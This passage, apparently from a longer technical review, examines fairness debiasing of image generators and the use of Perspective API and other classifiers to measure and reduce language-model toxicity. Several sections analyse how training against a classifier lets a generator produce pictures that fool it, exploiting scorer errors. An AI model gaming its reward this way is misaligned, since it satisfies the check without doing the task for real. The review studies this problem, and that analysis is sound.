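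A second classifier catches only some of the pictures that fool the first. Shen and colleagues trained separate gender and race classifiers for evaluation, which avoids the most obvious form of circular evaluation, using the same classifier to train a model and to grade it. A separate classifier exposes errors that depend on the exact parameters of the first, but it is much less useful against errors that both learned from the same data. For example, if nearly everyone wearing lipstick in the training photographs was labeled "female", a generator could get that label from both classifiers by putting lipstick on men. A classifier trained on different photographs, labeled by different annotators, is a stronger check, but it may still share errors with the first, as the classifiers in Qiu and colleagues' mugshot test did.

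Shen and colleagues' own results show the limits of this safeguard. They measured nearly the same gender gap for the U-Net version (0.22) and the text-encoder version (0.23), so their evaluation did not reveal the problem that the lead author saw. Either the evaluation classifier also mislabeled the misleading pictures, or those pictures were too rare to affect the average.

Pictures that mislead the classifier can also make a correction such as CLEAM increase the error. Suppose that before training, the classifier labeled 90% of women and 98% of men correctly. After training, it labels 50 of 100 pictures "female", but viewers see women in only 40 of those 50 and men in the other 60 pictures. The classifier now labels all the women correctly but only 50 of the 60 men, or 83%. Correcting with the old error rates would raise the measured share of women from 50% to 54.5%, farther from the true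 share of 40%.

### Training the text encoder

Shen and colleagues recommend training the text encoder or the artificial words and leaving the U-Net unchanged. They argue that this favors changes to the overall depiction of a person over small pixel details that signal gender.

The argument is plausible. With a fixed U-Net, the generator can make only images that the original U-Net would produce for some input, which rules out many of the pixel patterns that a retrained U-Net could add. The lower similarity score of 0.77 is consistent with training replacing more of the people. But the gradient still comes from the same classifier, and training can still push the text encoder toward visible shortcuts. If long hair and makeup are the most reliable way to get the label "female", training will favor women who have them. Viewers would agree with the label, so the share of women would be right,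 but the generator would produce a narrower range of women.

Training the text encoder for gender and race also has side effects. The lead author noticed some less natural faces, noisier cartoons and what seemed to be a worse likeness of the rapper Snoop Dogg. These observations come from a small set of pictures, and the original generator sometimes produced unnatural faces too.

A small study could test the remedy directly. Viewers would label a few hundred pictures each from the text-encoder and U-Net versions, without knowing which version made which picture. If Shen and colleagues are right, the classifier should disagree with the viewers more often on the U-Net's pictures.

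### Methods that keep the classifier out of the gradient

Several later methods avoid sending gradients through an attribute classifier. In *PopAlign*, Li, Singh and Grover (2024) train a generator to prefer one set of pictures over another, because a single picture of a male doctor is no evidence of bias. They worked with Stable Diffusion XL, which drew 6 women in 100 pictures of a doctor and none in 100 pictures of an engineer. The model would almost never produce a balanced set by chance, so they made the preferred sets with prompts that named a group, such as "Asian male engineer", and the rejected sets with the plain prompt "engineer".

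A classifier and a face detector only filter these sets, removing pictures that do not match their prompts or are too unclear to judge, such as those of astronauts in helmets. The generator therefore gets no information about how to alter pixels to change a label. However, it is trained on its own pictures of each group, including any stereotypes that appear when a prompt names the group. The filter is likely to keep stereotyped pictures because the faces in them are easy to classify.

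Li and colleagues used DeepFace to evaluate the new generator on 100 new prompts, with 100 pictures for each. The fairness discrepancy fell from 0.417 to 0.184 for gender and from 0.666 to 0.258 for race. With two genders, a discrepancy of 0.184 corresponds to a split of 37% to 63%. Because classifiers make mistakes, Li and colleagues also showed people sets of five pictures from the old and new generators. People generally judged the new sets fairer and about equal in quality. So the change was visible, but five pictures are too few to tell a 37% share from a 50% one.

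*LightFair* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains the text encoder without an attribute classifier. It generates pictures of each group, such as male and female doctors, and uses CLIP to turn each picture into a list of numbers, its embedding. It then adjusts the text encoder until the embedding of the plain prompt is equally far from the average embedding of each group. It keeps the original text encoder for the early steps of generation, which settle the general layout.

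The proof that equal distances give equal group shares needs strong assumptions, including that the generator always draws what the prompt describes. In practice, the equivalence is only approximate. On six occupations, the gender gap fell from 0.73 to 0.30 and the race gap from 0.54 to 0.18, as measured by external classifiers.

Han and colleagues also retested Shen and colleagues' method and measured gaps of 0.38 for gender and 0.20 for race. The method reduced the original generator's gender gap by about half, whereas Shen and colleagues had reported a reduction of about two-thirds. Images that fool the classifier could explain some of the difference, but so could the new prompts and occupations. Changing only the classifier would separate the two explanations.

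### Reinforcement learning and steering

In reinforcement learning, a generator makes a group of pictures, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce pictures like those with high scores. *HoloFair* (2026) bases the score on how many pictures in the group share a label:

reward = log((N − N_k + ε) ÷ (N_k + ε))

N is the number of pictures, N_k is the number the classifier puts in category k, and ε is a constant that prevents division by zero. If the classifier labels 12 of 16 people male, each picture labeled "female" gets a reward of about +1.1 and each picture labeled "male" gets about −1.1. If it labels eight people male and eight female, every reward is 0. For attributes with more than two categories, the method subtracts the average reward.

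This method does not use gradients from the classifier, so the generator can find pictures that mislead the classifier only by producing them. But a picture of a man that the classifier mislabels as female gets the same +1.1 as a picture of a woman. If the generator produces such pictures often enough, training will make them more common.

*Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) has a better design for detecting over-optimization. The training reward comes from CLIP, which scores each picture for five perceived races and two perceived genders. Three tools then grade the trained generator: the same CLIP scorer, plus FairFace and the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL, which were not used in training. An improvement in the CLIP grade alone would be a clear sign of over-optimization. If all three grades improved, the gain would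 not depend on a quirk of CLIP, though the tools could still share some errors.

Some researchers steer each picture while it forms, without changing the generator's parameters. *Training-Free Debiasing of Diffusion Models via CLIP-Guided Denoising Optimization* (Kim, Kim and Baik, 2026) uses feedback from CLIP to adjust the numbers that represent the prompt. This avoids the expense of retraining, but it still optimizes pictures toward a model's output, so the same kind of error is possible.

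Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön steer image generators without such feedback. They compare the embeddings of prompts with and without a group's name, such as "a photo of a Black nurse" and "a photo of a nurse", and average the difference over many occupations. Adding this difference while the model generates a person makes that person look more like a member of the group. They then evaluate the images with FairFace, but this test is not fully independent because they also used FairFace's labels to choose the steering strength.

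They also ran the most informative human study in this group of papers. In 65 online sessions, raters compared pairs of pictures and chose the one with more diverse people. The raters picked the new method over each of five alternatives about nine times in ten. Their agreement was fairly high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73.

| Method | Source of the training or steering signal | Grader of group shares | What people judged |
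|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and colleagues | Gradients from gender and race classifiers | Separately trained classifiers | Whether labels matched appearance, in examples that the lead author checked |
| Li and colleagues | Pictures from prompts that name a group, filtered by a classifier | DeepFace | Fairness and quality of sets of five pictures |
| Han and colleagues | Distances between CLIP embeddings | External gender and race classifiers | User experience |
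| Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön | Differences between text embeddings | FairFace | Diversity, match to the prompt and overall preference |

All four teams used classifiers to measure the group shares they report. People's judgments support the claim that the pictures became more varied, but they do not measure how many women or Black people a viewer would count.

### Choosing the target distribution

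Even a perfect classifier would not determine what share of images should have each label. Shen and colleagues' method uses the target distribution only when it draws labels for a batch, and the developer can choose any distribution.

Most of these methods aim for equal shares. *KG-FairDiff* (2026), for example, rewrites prompts until a classifier's labels are balanced, and its formula gives each of n categories a target of 1/n. Equal shares are simple and require no statistics about the world, but they depend on the list of categories. With four racial classes, one of them Asian, the target for Asian people is 25%. If the developer splits that class into East Asian and Southeast Asian, each of the five classes has a target of 20%, and the combined target for Asian people rises to 40%.

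Population shares avoid this problem because splitting a group also splits its share. The developer still has to choose a population, such as a country's adults or the people who now work in the occupation. Matching the current workforce makes the pictures accurate in one sense, but also repeats any exclusion that shaped that workforce. Shen and colleagues worry that skewed pictures can restrict opportunities for minority groups, which is a reason to depart from current shares in at least some uses.

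A third option is to let the user choose the target. Shen and colleagues demonstrated this with a target of 75% young and 25% old people, where "young" meant under about 40, while also balancing gender and race. The original generator drew 20.2% old people on average, but the share varied widely by occupation, and all its senators were old. Training for gender and race alone lowered the average to 14.7%. When age was added to the target, the average was 24.8%, and the standard deviation across occupations fell from 26 percentage points to 9.

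Shen and colleagues applied the age target within each combination of gender and race. With only separate percentages for age, gender and race, a generator could have met all three targets by drawing its young people as white women and its old people as Black men.

Developers must also decide whether the target applies across pictures or within each one. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön tested an earlier method of theirs that steers everyone in a picture toward the same group. With the generator FLUX.1-Dev, it lowered the deviation ratio for race from 0.75 to 0.08, close to perfect balance. But diversity within pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.52 to 0.29, because each picture tended to show a group of similar people. Steering each person separately raised that diversity to 0.79, with a deviation ratio of 0.30. The better method depends on whether the user wants one picture of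 a mixed team or a balanced collection of pictures.

Some prompts should perhaps have no demographic target. *KG-FairDiff* keeps any group the user names and varies only the other attributes, so "a female nurse" stays female. Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön admit that their system would still vary the gender in "four male doctors". Li and colleagues discuss a harder case, "the president of the United States", which names no gender. A picture of a woman would reflect that anyone may hold the office, but no woman had held it when they wrote, and the picture would be false for a president in the 1800s. They left such prompts out of their experiments.

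## What a toxicity score measures

The standard classifier for toxic text is Perspective API, a free online service that Google's Jigsaw unit launched in 2017. A developer sends it a text and gets back a toxicity score and scores for narrower attributes such as insult, threat and profanity. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study it. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of these papers, to study online discussion in 50, and to filter language models' training text in 29. The rest compared other classifiers with it or criticized it. Jigsaw announced in *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that the service will stop working after December 31, 2026, citing lower demand for a standalone tool.

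### "And" in the definition, "or" in the instructions

Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and also "likely to make someone leave a discussion". But the people who labeled the training comments could count a comment as toxic if it met either condition. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) quotes the labelers' instructions, which cover rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments "or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave a discussion".

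| Comment | Rude | Drives people away | Toxic by the definition | Toxic by the instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A slur aimed at another commenter | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Friends trading insults over a game | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A polite but gruesome account of an accident | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| A recipe | No | No | No | No |

An annotator who marks every rude comment as toxic is following the instructions, although the word "otherwise" might suggest that rudeness counts only because it drives people away. A model trained on those labels will tend to give friendly insults a high score.

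At least ten crowdworkers rated each comment on a four-point scale from "not toxic" to "very toxic". They saw eight examples for orientation but not the conversation around the comment. Jigsaw combined their ratings into a single label. The labels therefore reflect what annotators found rude or guessed would make other people leave, and don't measure whether anyone left.

Whether toxic comments make people leave is in dispute. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues in which people spent less time on social media after the researchers removed toxic content from their feeds. Jigsaw started from a survey in which 27% of American internet users said they had decided not to post something after seeing someone harassed. Both findings can be true, since a quarrel can silence its targets and hold the attention of spectators. If so, the chance that "someone"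 leaves depends on who that person is, and a single score for the text cannot show how it varies between people.

Jigsaw's definition of toxicity fits a chatbot even less well. Rauh, Mellor and colleagues point out in *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) that readers may react differently to a text when they know a model wrote it. For example, members of a group can reclaim a slur among themselves, but a model belongs to no group. Many tests of language models also measure whether a text harms the people it describes, whereas Jigsaw's definition concerns the people who read it. Researchers who use Perspective cannot adjust the definition to suit their question.

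### What the text alone leaves out

Perspective scores each text in isolation. Rauh and colleagues give the example of a programmer who writes that some experiments have a bug and adds, "They should all be killed." The second sentence is harmless after the first, but read alone it sounds like a call for murder.

A similar problem arises with chatbots. If a user asks whether to send a colleague a string of insults and the chatbot answers "Yes, go ahead", the reply contains nothing that a toxicity classifier would recognize as toxic. If the chatbot instead quotes one of the insults to explain why it would hurt, the score may be high. Hartmann and colleagues cite studies of human writing in which Perspective made both kinds of error. It labeled replies that argued against hate as hateful and flagged reclaimed slurs too often, and it systematically missed implicit hate speech, which readers recognize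 only from background knowledge.

In 2023 Talas and Hutchings reported that Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of each input, a limit that Jigsaw's documentation does not mention. A chatbot reply of 300 words has about 1,800 characters, so the score would cover little more than a quarter of it. To cover the whole reply, a developer has to split it into pieces and choose whether to average the scores or take the highest.

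### What a score of 0.7 means

Jigsaw describes the score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the text as toxic. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* gives the example of a comment that 7 out of 10 people rate as toxic, for which a model might predict 70%. On this reading, a score of 0.7 also implies that three in ten readers would not perceive the text as toxic. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) likewise calls the model's output a toxicity probability.

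Hartmann and colleagues interpret the score as the model's confidence that a text is toxic, assuming an even split between toxic and non-toxic texts, which almost no real collection has. According to Jigsaw's 2017 technical documentation, which they cite, Jigsaw normalized scores against a dataset with that split. They deny that the score corresponds to agreement among annotators, to severity or to how common toxicity is.

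As with gender scores calibrated on equal numbers of women and men, the difference matters when one class is rare. Suppose that 0.7 means a 70% chance of toxicity in the balanced dataset. If only 2% of a chatbot's replies are toxic, and its toxic and harmless replies otherwise resemble those in the dataset, the odds that a reply scoring 0.7 is toxic are:

(0.7 ÷ 0.3) × (0.02 ÷ 0.98) ≈ 0.048

That is a chance of about 4.5%.

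Jigsaw's interpretation of the score also doesn't specify which readers it describes. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021) reports that whether people rate a comment as toxic correlates with their experience of harassment, whether they belong to a frequently targeted group, and their attitudes toward filtering online speech. A score could therefore match the share of Jigsaw's annotators who found a comment toxic but not the share of a chatbot's users who would. The scores may still rank texts sensibly, which is enough for a moderator who wants to read the worst comments first. Averaging them requires more than a sensible ranking, because an average treats the difference between 0.2 and 0.3 as equal to the difference between 0.8 and 0.9.

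Even a perfectly calibrated score would not measure severity. In an example from Google Cloud's *Moderating text*, the documentation for a similar service, "The robot punched me" might get a higher probability of being unsafe than "The robot slashed me up", although the second sentence describes worse violence.

### Thresholds and repeated sampling

Researchers often turn scores into labels by choosing a threshold. RealToxicityPrompts (Gehman et al., 2020) used 0.5. This widely used test, built from about 100,000 web sentences, gives a language model the beginning of a sentence to continue. Others have used 0.7, and Hartmann and colleagues found that papers often don't report the threshold. Jigsaw recommended thresholds, but other researchers had validated them only for particular texts and tasks.

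A better way to choose a threshold is to have people label a sample of the texts, then count the false alarms and misses at each threshold. The right balance between the two depends on how the scores will be used. A moderator who checks every flagged comment can set the threshold low, because a false alarm takes only a moment to read. But if nobody checks the flagged replies when measuring a toxicity rate, every false alarm counts as a toxic reply.

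Some summary statistics magnify these false alarms. In RealToxicityPrompts, the model continues each prompt 25 times. "Expected maximum toxicity" is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts. "Toxicity probability" is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scores above 0.5. Suppose a model never writes anything toxic, but the classifier wrongly flags 1% of its continuations, independently. The model's toxicity probability would be 1 − 0.99²⁵, or 22%, because one false alarm in 25 continuations is enough for a prompt to count. Its "toxic fraction", the share of all continuations that score above 0.5, would be 1%.

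### Identity terms, dialects and languages

In 2018 Dixon and colleagues at Jigsaw reported that Perspective gave high scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". The training comments included many insults that used words like "gay", so the model had learned to associate those words with toxicity. The team listed 51 identity terms and added Wikipedia articles containing them to the training data, treating the articles as non-toxic. They added enough articles that the proportion of toxic texts among those containing each term matched the proportion in the data overall. They measured the improvement by inserting the terms into template sentences. Rieder and Skop note that this works well for the listed terms, but the list omits markers of social class, for instance.

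The association also differed between languages. AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google* reports that Perspective scored a friendly comment whose writer mentions being a gay man at 30% in English, 71% in German and 5% in French. A developer using a 50% threshold would have counted it as toxic only in German. Nogara and colleagues (2025) later found that Perspective rated German text in general as more toxic than comparable text in other languages.

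Toxicity classifiers can also score abusive text too low. Ghosh and colleagues (2021) found that an abusive Hindi word scored 0.10 while the same insult in English scored 0.97. Jigsaw replaced the model they tested the following year, but most of the new model's 38 million training records were still in English. Lees and colleagues measured how well the new model separated toxic comments from others, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The standard version scored 0.977 in English, 0.954 in Hindi written in Latin letters and 0.794 in Indonesian. A chatbot's toxicity rates in English and Indonesian are therefore hard to compare, even with the same classifier and threshold.

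Studies reviewed by Hartmann and colleagues found that Perspective also flags African American English disproportionately. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap et al., 2019) documented the same bias in academic classifiers. Perspective's bias could come from the annotators' unfamiliarity with the dialect, the instructions they received or the selection of comments. Outsiders cannot tell which, because Jigsaw did not document who the annotators were. The error matters most when a developer compares a chatbot's replies to different groups of users. If the chatbot adopts each user's dialect, the classifier may give its replies in African American English higher toxicity scores because of the dialect alone.

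### Swear words and subtle hostility

Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023), in *Critical Perspectives*, wrote 250 short examples to expose weaknesses in the Perspective classifier. A sentence that used the word "freaking" to express amazement that someone had surfed a 40-foot wave scored 67% for toxicity, while the claim that boys are better at math than girls scored only 25%. Perspective also rated all 18 harmless sentences with swear words as toxic.

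The researchers also compared Perspective with GPT-3, an early large language model, which they gave a few labeled examples. They used the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are toxic) with recall (the share of toxic texts that the classifier flags). Perspective scored 0.08 and GPT-3 scored 0.61. The comparison was unfair because the researchers had kept many of the toxic examples specifically because Perspective missed them. They had also supplied the human ratings themselves. On 1,000 tweets from an existing hate speech benchmark, the scores were much closer, at 0.48 for Perspective and 0.52 for GPT-3. GPT-3 also had trouble with swearing, and labeled 83% of the harmless sentences with swear words as toxic.

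Gervais and colleagues (2025) ran a more natural test, comparing Perspective's scores with human judgments of incivility in tweets by members of the US Congress. The best F1 at any threshold was 0.33, which a classifier would get if two-thirds of the tweets it flagged were civil and it missed two-thirds of the uncivil ones. Incivility differs from toxicity, since a politician can be uncivil without swearing or abusing anyone. The result is therefore strong evidence against using toxicity scores to measure incivility, as researchers had done, but much weaker evidence about how well the scores measure toxicity.

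### The silent updates

Jigsaw retrained Perspective repeatedly and could not promise to announce every change. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). In February 2023 they used Perspective to rescore the prompts in RealToxicityPrompts, which Gehman and colleagues had scored before September 2020.

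| | Published scores | Scores in February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts labeled toxic | 21,744 | 11,676 |
| Average toxicity of prompts | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| Full sentences scoring 0.75 or more | About 25,000 | 5,228 |

Pozzobon and colleagues report a 49% drop in toxic prompts, but their counts give 46%. Only 232 prompts changed from non-toxic to toxic.

They then rescored the replies of 37 models in HELM, a public benchmark whose organizers had scored each model when they added it. The toxic fraction changed for 13 models, which changed the ranks of 24. OpenAI's text-curie-001 rose from 35th place to 23rd, where first place is the least toxic. Its toxic fraction fell only from 0.107 to 0.090, but many models had nearly the same result. Newer versions of Perspective usually gave lower scores, so models that had joined the benchmark early looked more toxic than they would have if HELM had scored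 every model on the same day.

Research on reducing toxicity had the same problem. The paper introducing the UDDIA method compared its results with baseline figures from an older paper. If Perspective starts giving the same text lower scores between two papers, a new method can appear to reduce toxicity even if it has no effect. When Pozzobon and colleagues rescored UDDIA's output a few months after publication, its expected maximum toxicity fell from 33.2% to 23.6%.

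The update may have made the scores more valid by removing many false alarms, even though it made old and new results incomparable. If Jigsaw had numbered each version and kept the old ones available, it could have improved the scores while still letting researchers compare results. Rieder and Skop found that Jigsaw numbered its early releases, with a sixth version of the toxicity model in August 2018. By 2026 Hartmann and colleagues could find no public version number, so they recorded the time of each query instead.

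After Perspective shuts down, nobody will be able to rescore texts with it. Hartmann and colleagues have therefore published its scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which they collected between May and August 2026. Researchers can run a new classifier on the same texts and see where its scores differ from Perspective's, but they cannot use the archive to get Perspective scores for a new chatbot's output.

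### The case for Perspective

One advantage of Perspective is that it can score far more text than human raters could read. Jigsaw (2021) reported that Perspective was processing 500 million requests a day. Automated scoring also spares raters from reading highly toxic text, which Pozzobon and colleagues note can do them lasting psychological harm. The service was free, so a student could run the same test as a large company. This gave researchers a common reference point, and when they compare two models, errors that affect both equally cancel out.

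Jigsaw was also unusually open for a commercial provider. It published papers, datasets and descriptions of its English toxicity model, and it ran a public competition to reduce the identity-term bias that its own team had found. But the main training data stayed proprietary, and Rieder and Skop found little information about most other languages. Hartmann and colleagues acknowledge that Jigsaw's openness is one reason Perspective's faults are so well known, and they warn against concluding that Perspective was worse than competitors that nobody can inspect.

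Evidence that toxicity scores agree with human judgments is mixed. Lees and colleagues report an impressive result of 0.977 in English, on comments that users had sent to the service. But *Something Just Like TRuST* (2025) cites two studies from 2021 that found only a moderate correlation with human judgments. One of them was about language models, whose output differs from the online comments that Perspective learned from. In a test on one representative day of Twitter posts, Perspective detected hate speech poorly but still did better than the academic models.

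Perspective is easiest to defend when it helps human moderators sort comments, which is the job Jigsaw designed it for. Jigsaw advised against fully automated moderation because Perspective would always make some mistakes. A moderator who reads the flagged comments can overrule the classifier, but an automated benchmark uses the scores without human review. If developers also train the language model being evaluated on those scores, the evaluation becomes circular.

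### Open classifiers and moderation services

The most widely used open alternative to Perspective is Detoxify. Researchers can keep a copy of it, so unannounced updates won't affect their results. But it was trained on the comments and labels that Jigsaw released for its three public competitions, so its scores reflect Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. Its documentation warns that it scores profanity as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author". It covers only seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen.

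OpenAI's moderation service sorts text into thirteen fixed categories. Developers call the current model by the name "omni-moderation-latest", and OpenAI can change which model that name refers to. A researcher who switches from Perspective to this service therefore replaces one company's definition and update schedule with another's. *Optimus* (2025) reported average F1 scores of 74.5% for an earlier OpenAI model and 70% for Perspective. Its own classifiers, built from the language model LLaMA-2-Chat, did better than both, but *Optimus* predicts that they will lose accuracy as toxic language changes.

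Open guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma check text against a written policy. The policy is part of the input, so a developer can replace Jigsaw's definition with one that suits the application. For example, a policy could forbid all swearing in a children's tutor but allow it in a tool for novelists.

### Language models as judges

General-purpose language models offer the same freedom. Motte measured offensive tweets by members of Congress with Perspective and also with a language model, given a custom definition of political incivility that excluded respectful criticism. This addresses the mismatch behind the F1 of 0.33, because the language model was at least instructed to measure the right construct. In a study of posts from the 2024 US election, Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026) used a language model to classify political alignment, after checking it against human judgments,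 but took their toxicity scores from Perspective.

*How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about immigration, rejected Perspective because its scores measure the likelihood of toxicity rather than its severity. The researchers instead asked language models to rate toxicity from 1 to 5 and compared the ratings with those of people. GPT-4.1-nano performed best, but they chose the smaller Gemma3-4B because OpenAI's service would have cost nearly ten times as much. They also cite a study in which GPT-4 Turbo's ratings of English text closely matched human ratings. Stronger models have since appeared, so these results probably understate how well language models can now rate toxicity in English, and they are much weaker evidence about other languages.

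A language model's ability to judge context helps only if the developer supplies some. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes a prompt for classifying comments from one of Jigsaw's competitions with a language model. The prompt restates the competition's six labels as instructions and defines a comment as toxic if it fits any of them. One label is "profanity or sexual vulgarity", so a model that follows the prompt will flag a friendly swear word even if it recognizes the joke. The model receives only the comment, not the conversation around it, and must answer 0 or 1, so it cannot indicate uncertainty. The prompt is a reasonable way to reproduce Jigsaw's labels, but a developer who used it to evaluate a chatbot would reproduce several of Perspective's faults too.

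*TriEval* (2026) uses a language model as a judge because Perspective can change between versions. However, the company that hosts a language model can also update it without notice or withdraw it, and changing a few words in the prompt may shift the results even if the model stays the same.

| Instrument | Who defines toxicity | Can a researcher keep the same version? |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | Jigsaw | No |
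| Detoxify | Jigsaw, through the training labels | Yes |
| OpenAI's moderation service | OpenAI | Not through the "latest" name |
| Open guard model | Whoever writes the policy | Yes, with the policy |
| Open language model as judge | Whoever writes the prompt | Yes, with the prompt |
| Hosted language model as judge | Whoever writes the prompt | Only while the company offers it |

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that no available classifier both states clearly what it measures and has a fixed version that others can cite. They object that researchers seldom track changes to their prompts for guard models. But this is a fault in how the models are used, and researchers can correct it by publishing the exact prompt with the model's weights or version number. They would still have to check the prompt and model together against human judgments, since the model may misapply even a clearly written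 policy.

Defining toxicity in a prompt also creates a problem that better record-keeping cannot fix. The prompt's writer often works for the company whose chatbot is being tested, and can choose a definition that favors it. Even honest developers will choose different definitions for different products. If one company counts all profanity and another counts only abuse aimed at a person, their toxicity rates are not comparable, even if both judges are accurate. Companies that want to compare their chatbots therefore need to agree on a shared definition and report results under it as well as under their own.

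## Training language models toward low toxicity scores

Developers use toxicity classifiers both to measure language models' outputs and to change them. They remove high-scoring documents from the training corpus, steer or reject outputs during generation, or reward low scores in reinforcement learning. Steering and rejection don't change the model's parameters, but they still favor text that the classifier scores as harmless, so they carry many of the same risks as training.

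### The RealToxicityPrompts metrics

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) introduced the test that much of this research uses. Its prompts are the first halves of web sentences, with 25,000 sentences drawn from each quarter of Perspective's toxicity scale. A prompt counts as toxic if the half-sentence itself scores above 0.5.

The model generates 25 continuations of each prompt, each up to 20 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Researchers report expected maximum toxicity (the highest score among each prompt's continuations, averaged over all prompts) and toxicity probability (the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5).

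For a small version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, the expected maximum toxicity was 0.51 on non-toxic prompts and 0.75 on toxic ones. The toxicity probabilities were 48% and 88%, respectively. If every non-toxic prompt carried the same risk, a toxicity probability of 48% would mean that 2.6% of continuations scored above 0.5.

The researchers also compared Perspective's labels with their own judgments of 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 outputs. Perspective was less accurate on the GPT-2 outputs, which are the kind of text it scores in this test. Agreement was 80%, compared with 88% on the web documents, and the correlation was 0.65, compared with 0.83.

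### Filtering, steering and rewarding

To filter a corpus, a developer scores each document and drops those above a threshold before training starts, including any that the classifier wrongly flags. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Google and DeepMind have reported filtering training text with Perspective, and the AI company Cohere has reported a related procedure. A developer can also train a finished model further on low-scoring documents, which takes less compute.

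Rejection works on the output. The model writes several continuations, and the system returns one with a low score.

Steering changes how a model chooses each token. One steering method, PPLM (plug and play language models), trains a small toxicity classifier on the model's internal activations. While the model writes, PPLM follows the classifier's gradient to shift those activations toward lower predicted toxicity, much as Shen and colleagues used a gradient to change faces. PPLM took Gehman and colleagues 14 seconds per continuation, compared with 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2.

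Another steering method, DExperts, uses two extra language models instead of a classifier. One, the "expert", has had further training on non-toxic comments, and the other, the "anti-expert", on toxic comments. Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, give the rule for combining them:

P(token) ∝ P_base(token) × (P_expert(token) ÷ P_anti(token))^α

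The exponent α sets the strength of the adjustment. If the expert gives a word a probability of 2% and the anti-expert gives it 8%, then with α = 1.5, the value Surana and colleagues used, the word's weight falls to an eighth of its original value before the system rescales all the weights to add up to 1. The weight falls this way for any word that is more common in toxic comments, which can include "gay" as well as slurs.

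In reinforcement learning, the reward can be as simple as 1 minus the toxicity score. Developers commonly subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model. If β is the weight of that penalty, the ideal result of training is:

P_new(text) ∝ P_old(text) × exp(reward ÷ β)

Small errors in the score can therefore have large effects. If two harmless replies were equally likely before training, and the classifier scores one of them 0.1 higher because of its dialect, training makes the other reply about 7 times as likely as that one with β = 0.05, and about 55 times as likely with β = 0.025.

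### Automatic scores and human ratings

The most thorough early test of these methods came from DeepMind. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on C4, a large collection of web text. They then trained versions of it on C4 after removing every document that Perspective scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. They also tried PPLM and rejection. For rejection, the system wrote up to four continuations and stopped at the first that a separate classifier scored below 0.01.

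| Method | Documents kept | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 100% | 87% | 44% |
| Filter at 0.2 | 85% | 63% | 28% |
| Filter at 0.1 | 57% | 56% | 20% |
| Filter at 0.05 | 22% | 41% | 17% |
| Rejection | 100% | 31% | 5% |
| Filter at 0.05 and rejection | 22% | 8% | 1% |

Adding PPLM to the last combination left both figures unchanged. The best earlier result, which Gehman and colleagues got by applying PPLM to GPT-2, was 49% on toxic prompts and 17% on non-toxic ones. Welbl and colleagues therefore report 6-fold and 17-fold reductions. The 17-fold figure is rough, because it relies on a rounded 1% that could be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%. The comparison may also understate the improvement, since Gehman and colleagues drew only 10 continuations per prompt with PPLM, which gave it fewer chances to produce a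 high toxicity score.

Welbl and colleagues used Perspective both to filter the training corpus and to evaluate the resulting model. They chose it as the filter because it came closest to the target of the automatic evaluation. To reject generated text, they deliberately used a different classifier, though it was trained on Civil Comments, a set of labeled comments that Jigsaw used in one of its competitions.

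Because these scores had become so low, Welbl and colleagues also had people rate the texts. They prepared 300 samples for each setting. At least three annotators from a pool of 49 read each prompt with its continuation and judged whether the continuation added to the toxicity already in the prompt. High scores had become rare, so the researchers included more high-scoring texts and corrected for this when they averaged. Agreement between annotators was moderate, with Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for the original model.

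Across the methods, average human toxicity ratings fell along with average Perspective scores, which is the best evidence in favor of detoxifying with a classifier. But after strong detoxification, high scores for individual continuations were unreliable, and annotators judged most continuations scoring above 0.75 to be harmless. With the strictest filter, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

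This pattern can arise even if training does not teach a model to exploit the classifier. Suppose a model writes 10,000 continuations, of which 200 are toxic, and the classifier flags 160 of those along with 40 harmless ones. Four out of five flags are correct. If detoxification cuts the toxic continuations to 10 and the classifier flags 8 of them, plus the same 40 harmless ones, only one flag in six is correct. Toxic continuations have fallen by 95%, but flags by only 76%. A developer who lowers the score further will then mostly be removing harmless text. Welbl and colleagues likewise doubted that further reductions in the automatic metric would make their models seem less toxic to people.

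### Text about and by marginalized groups

A language model's loss on a text is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives each token. It is higher for text the model predicts badly. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so adding 0.7 to the loss roughly doubles the perplexity.

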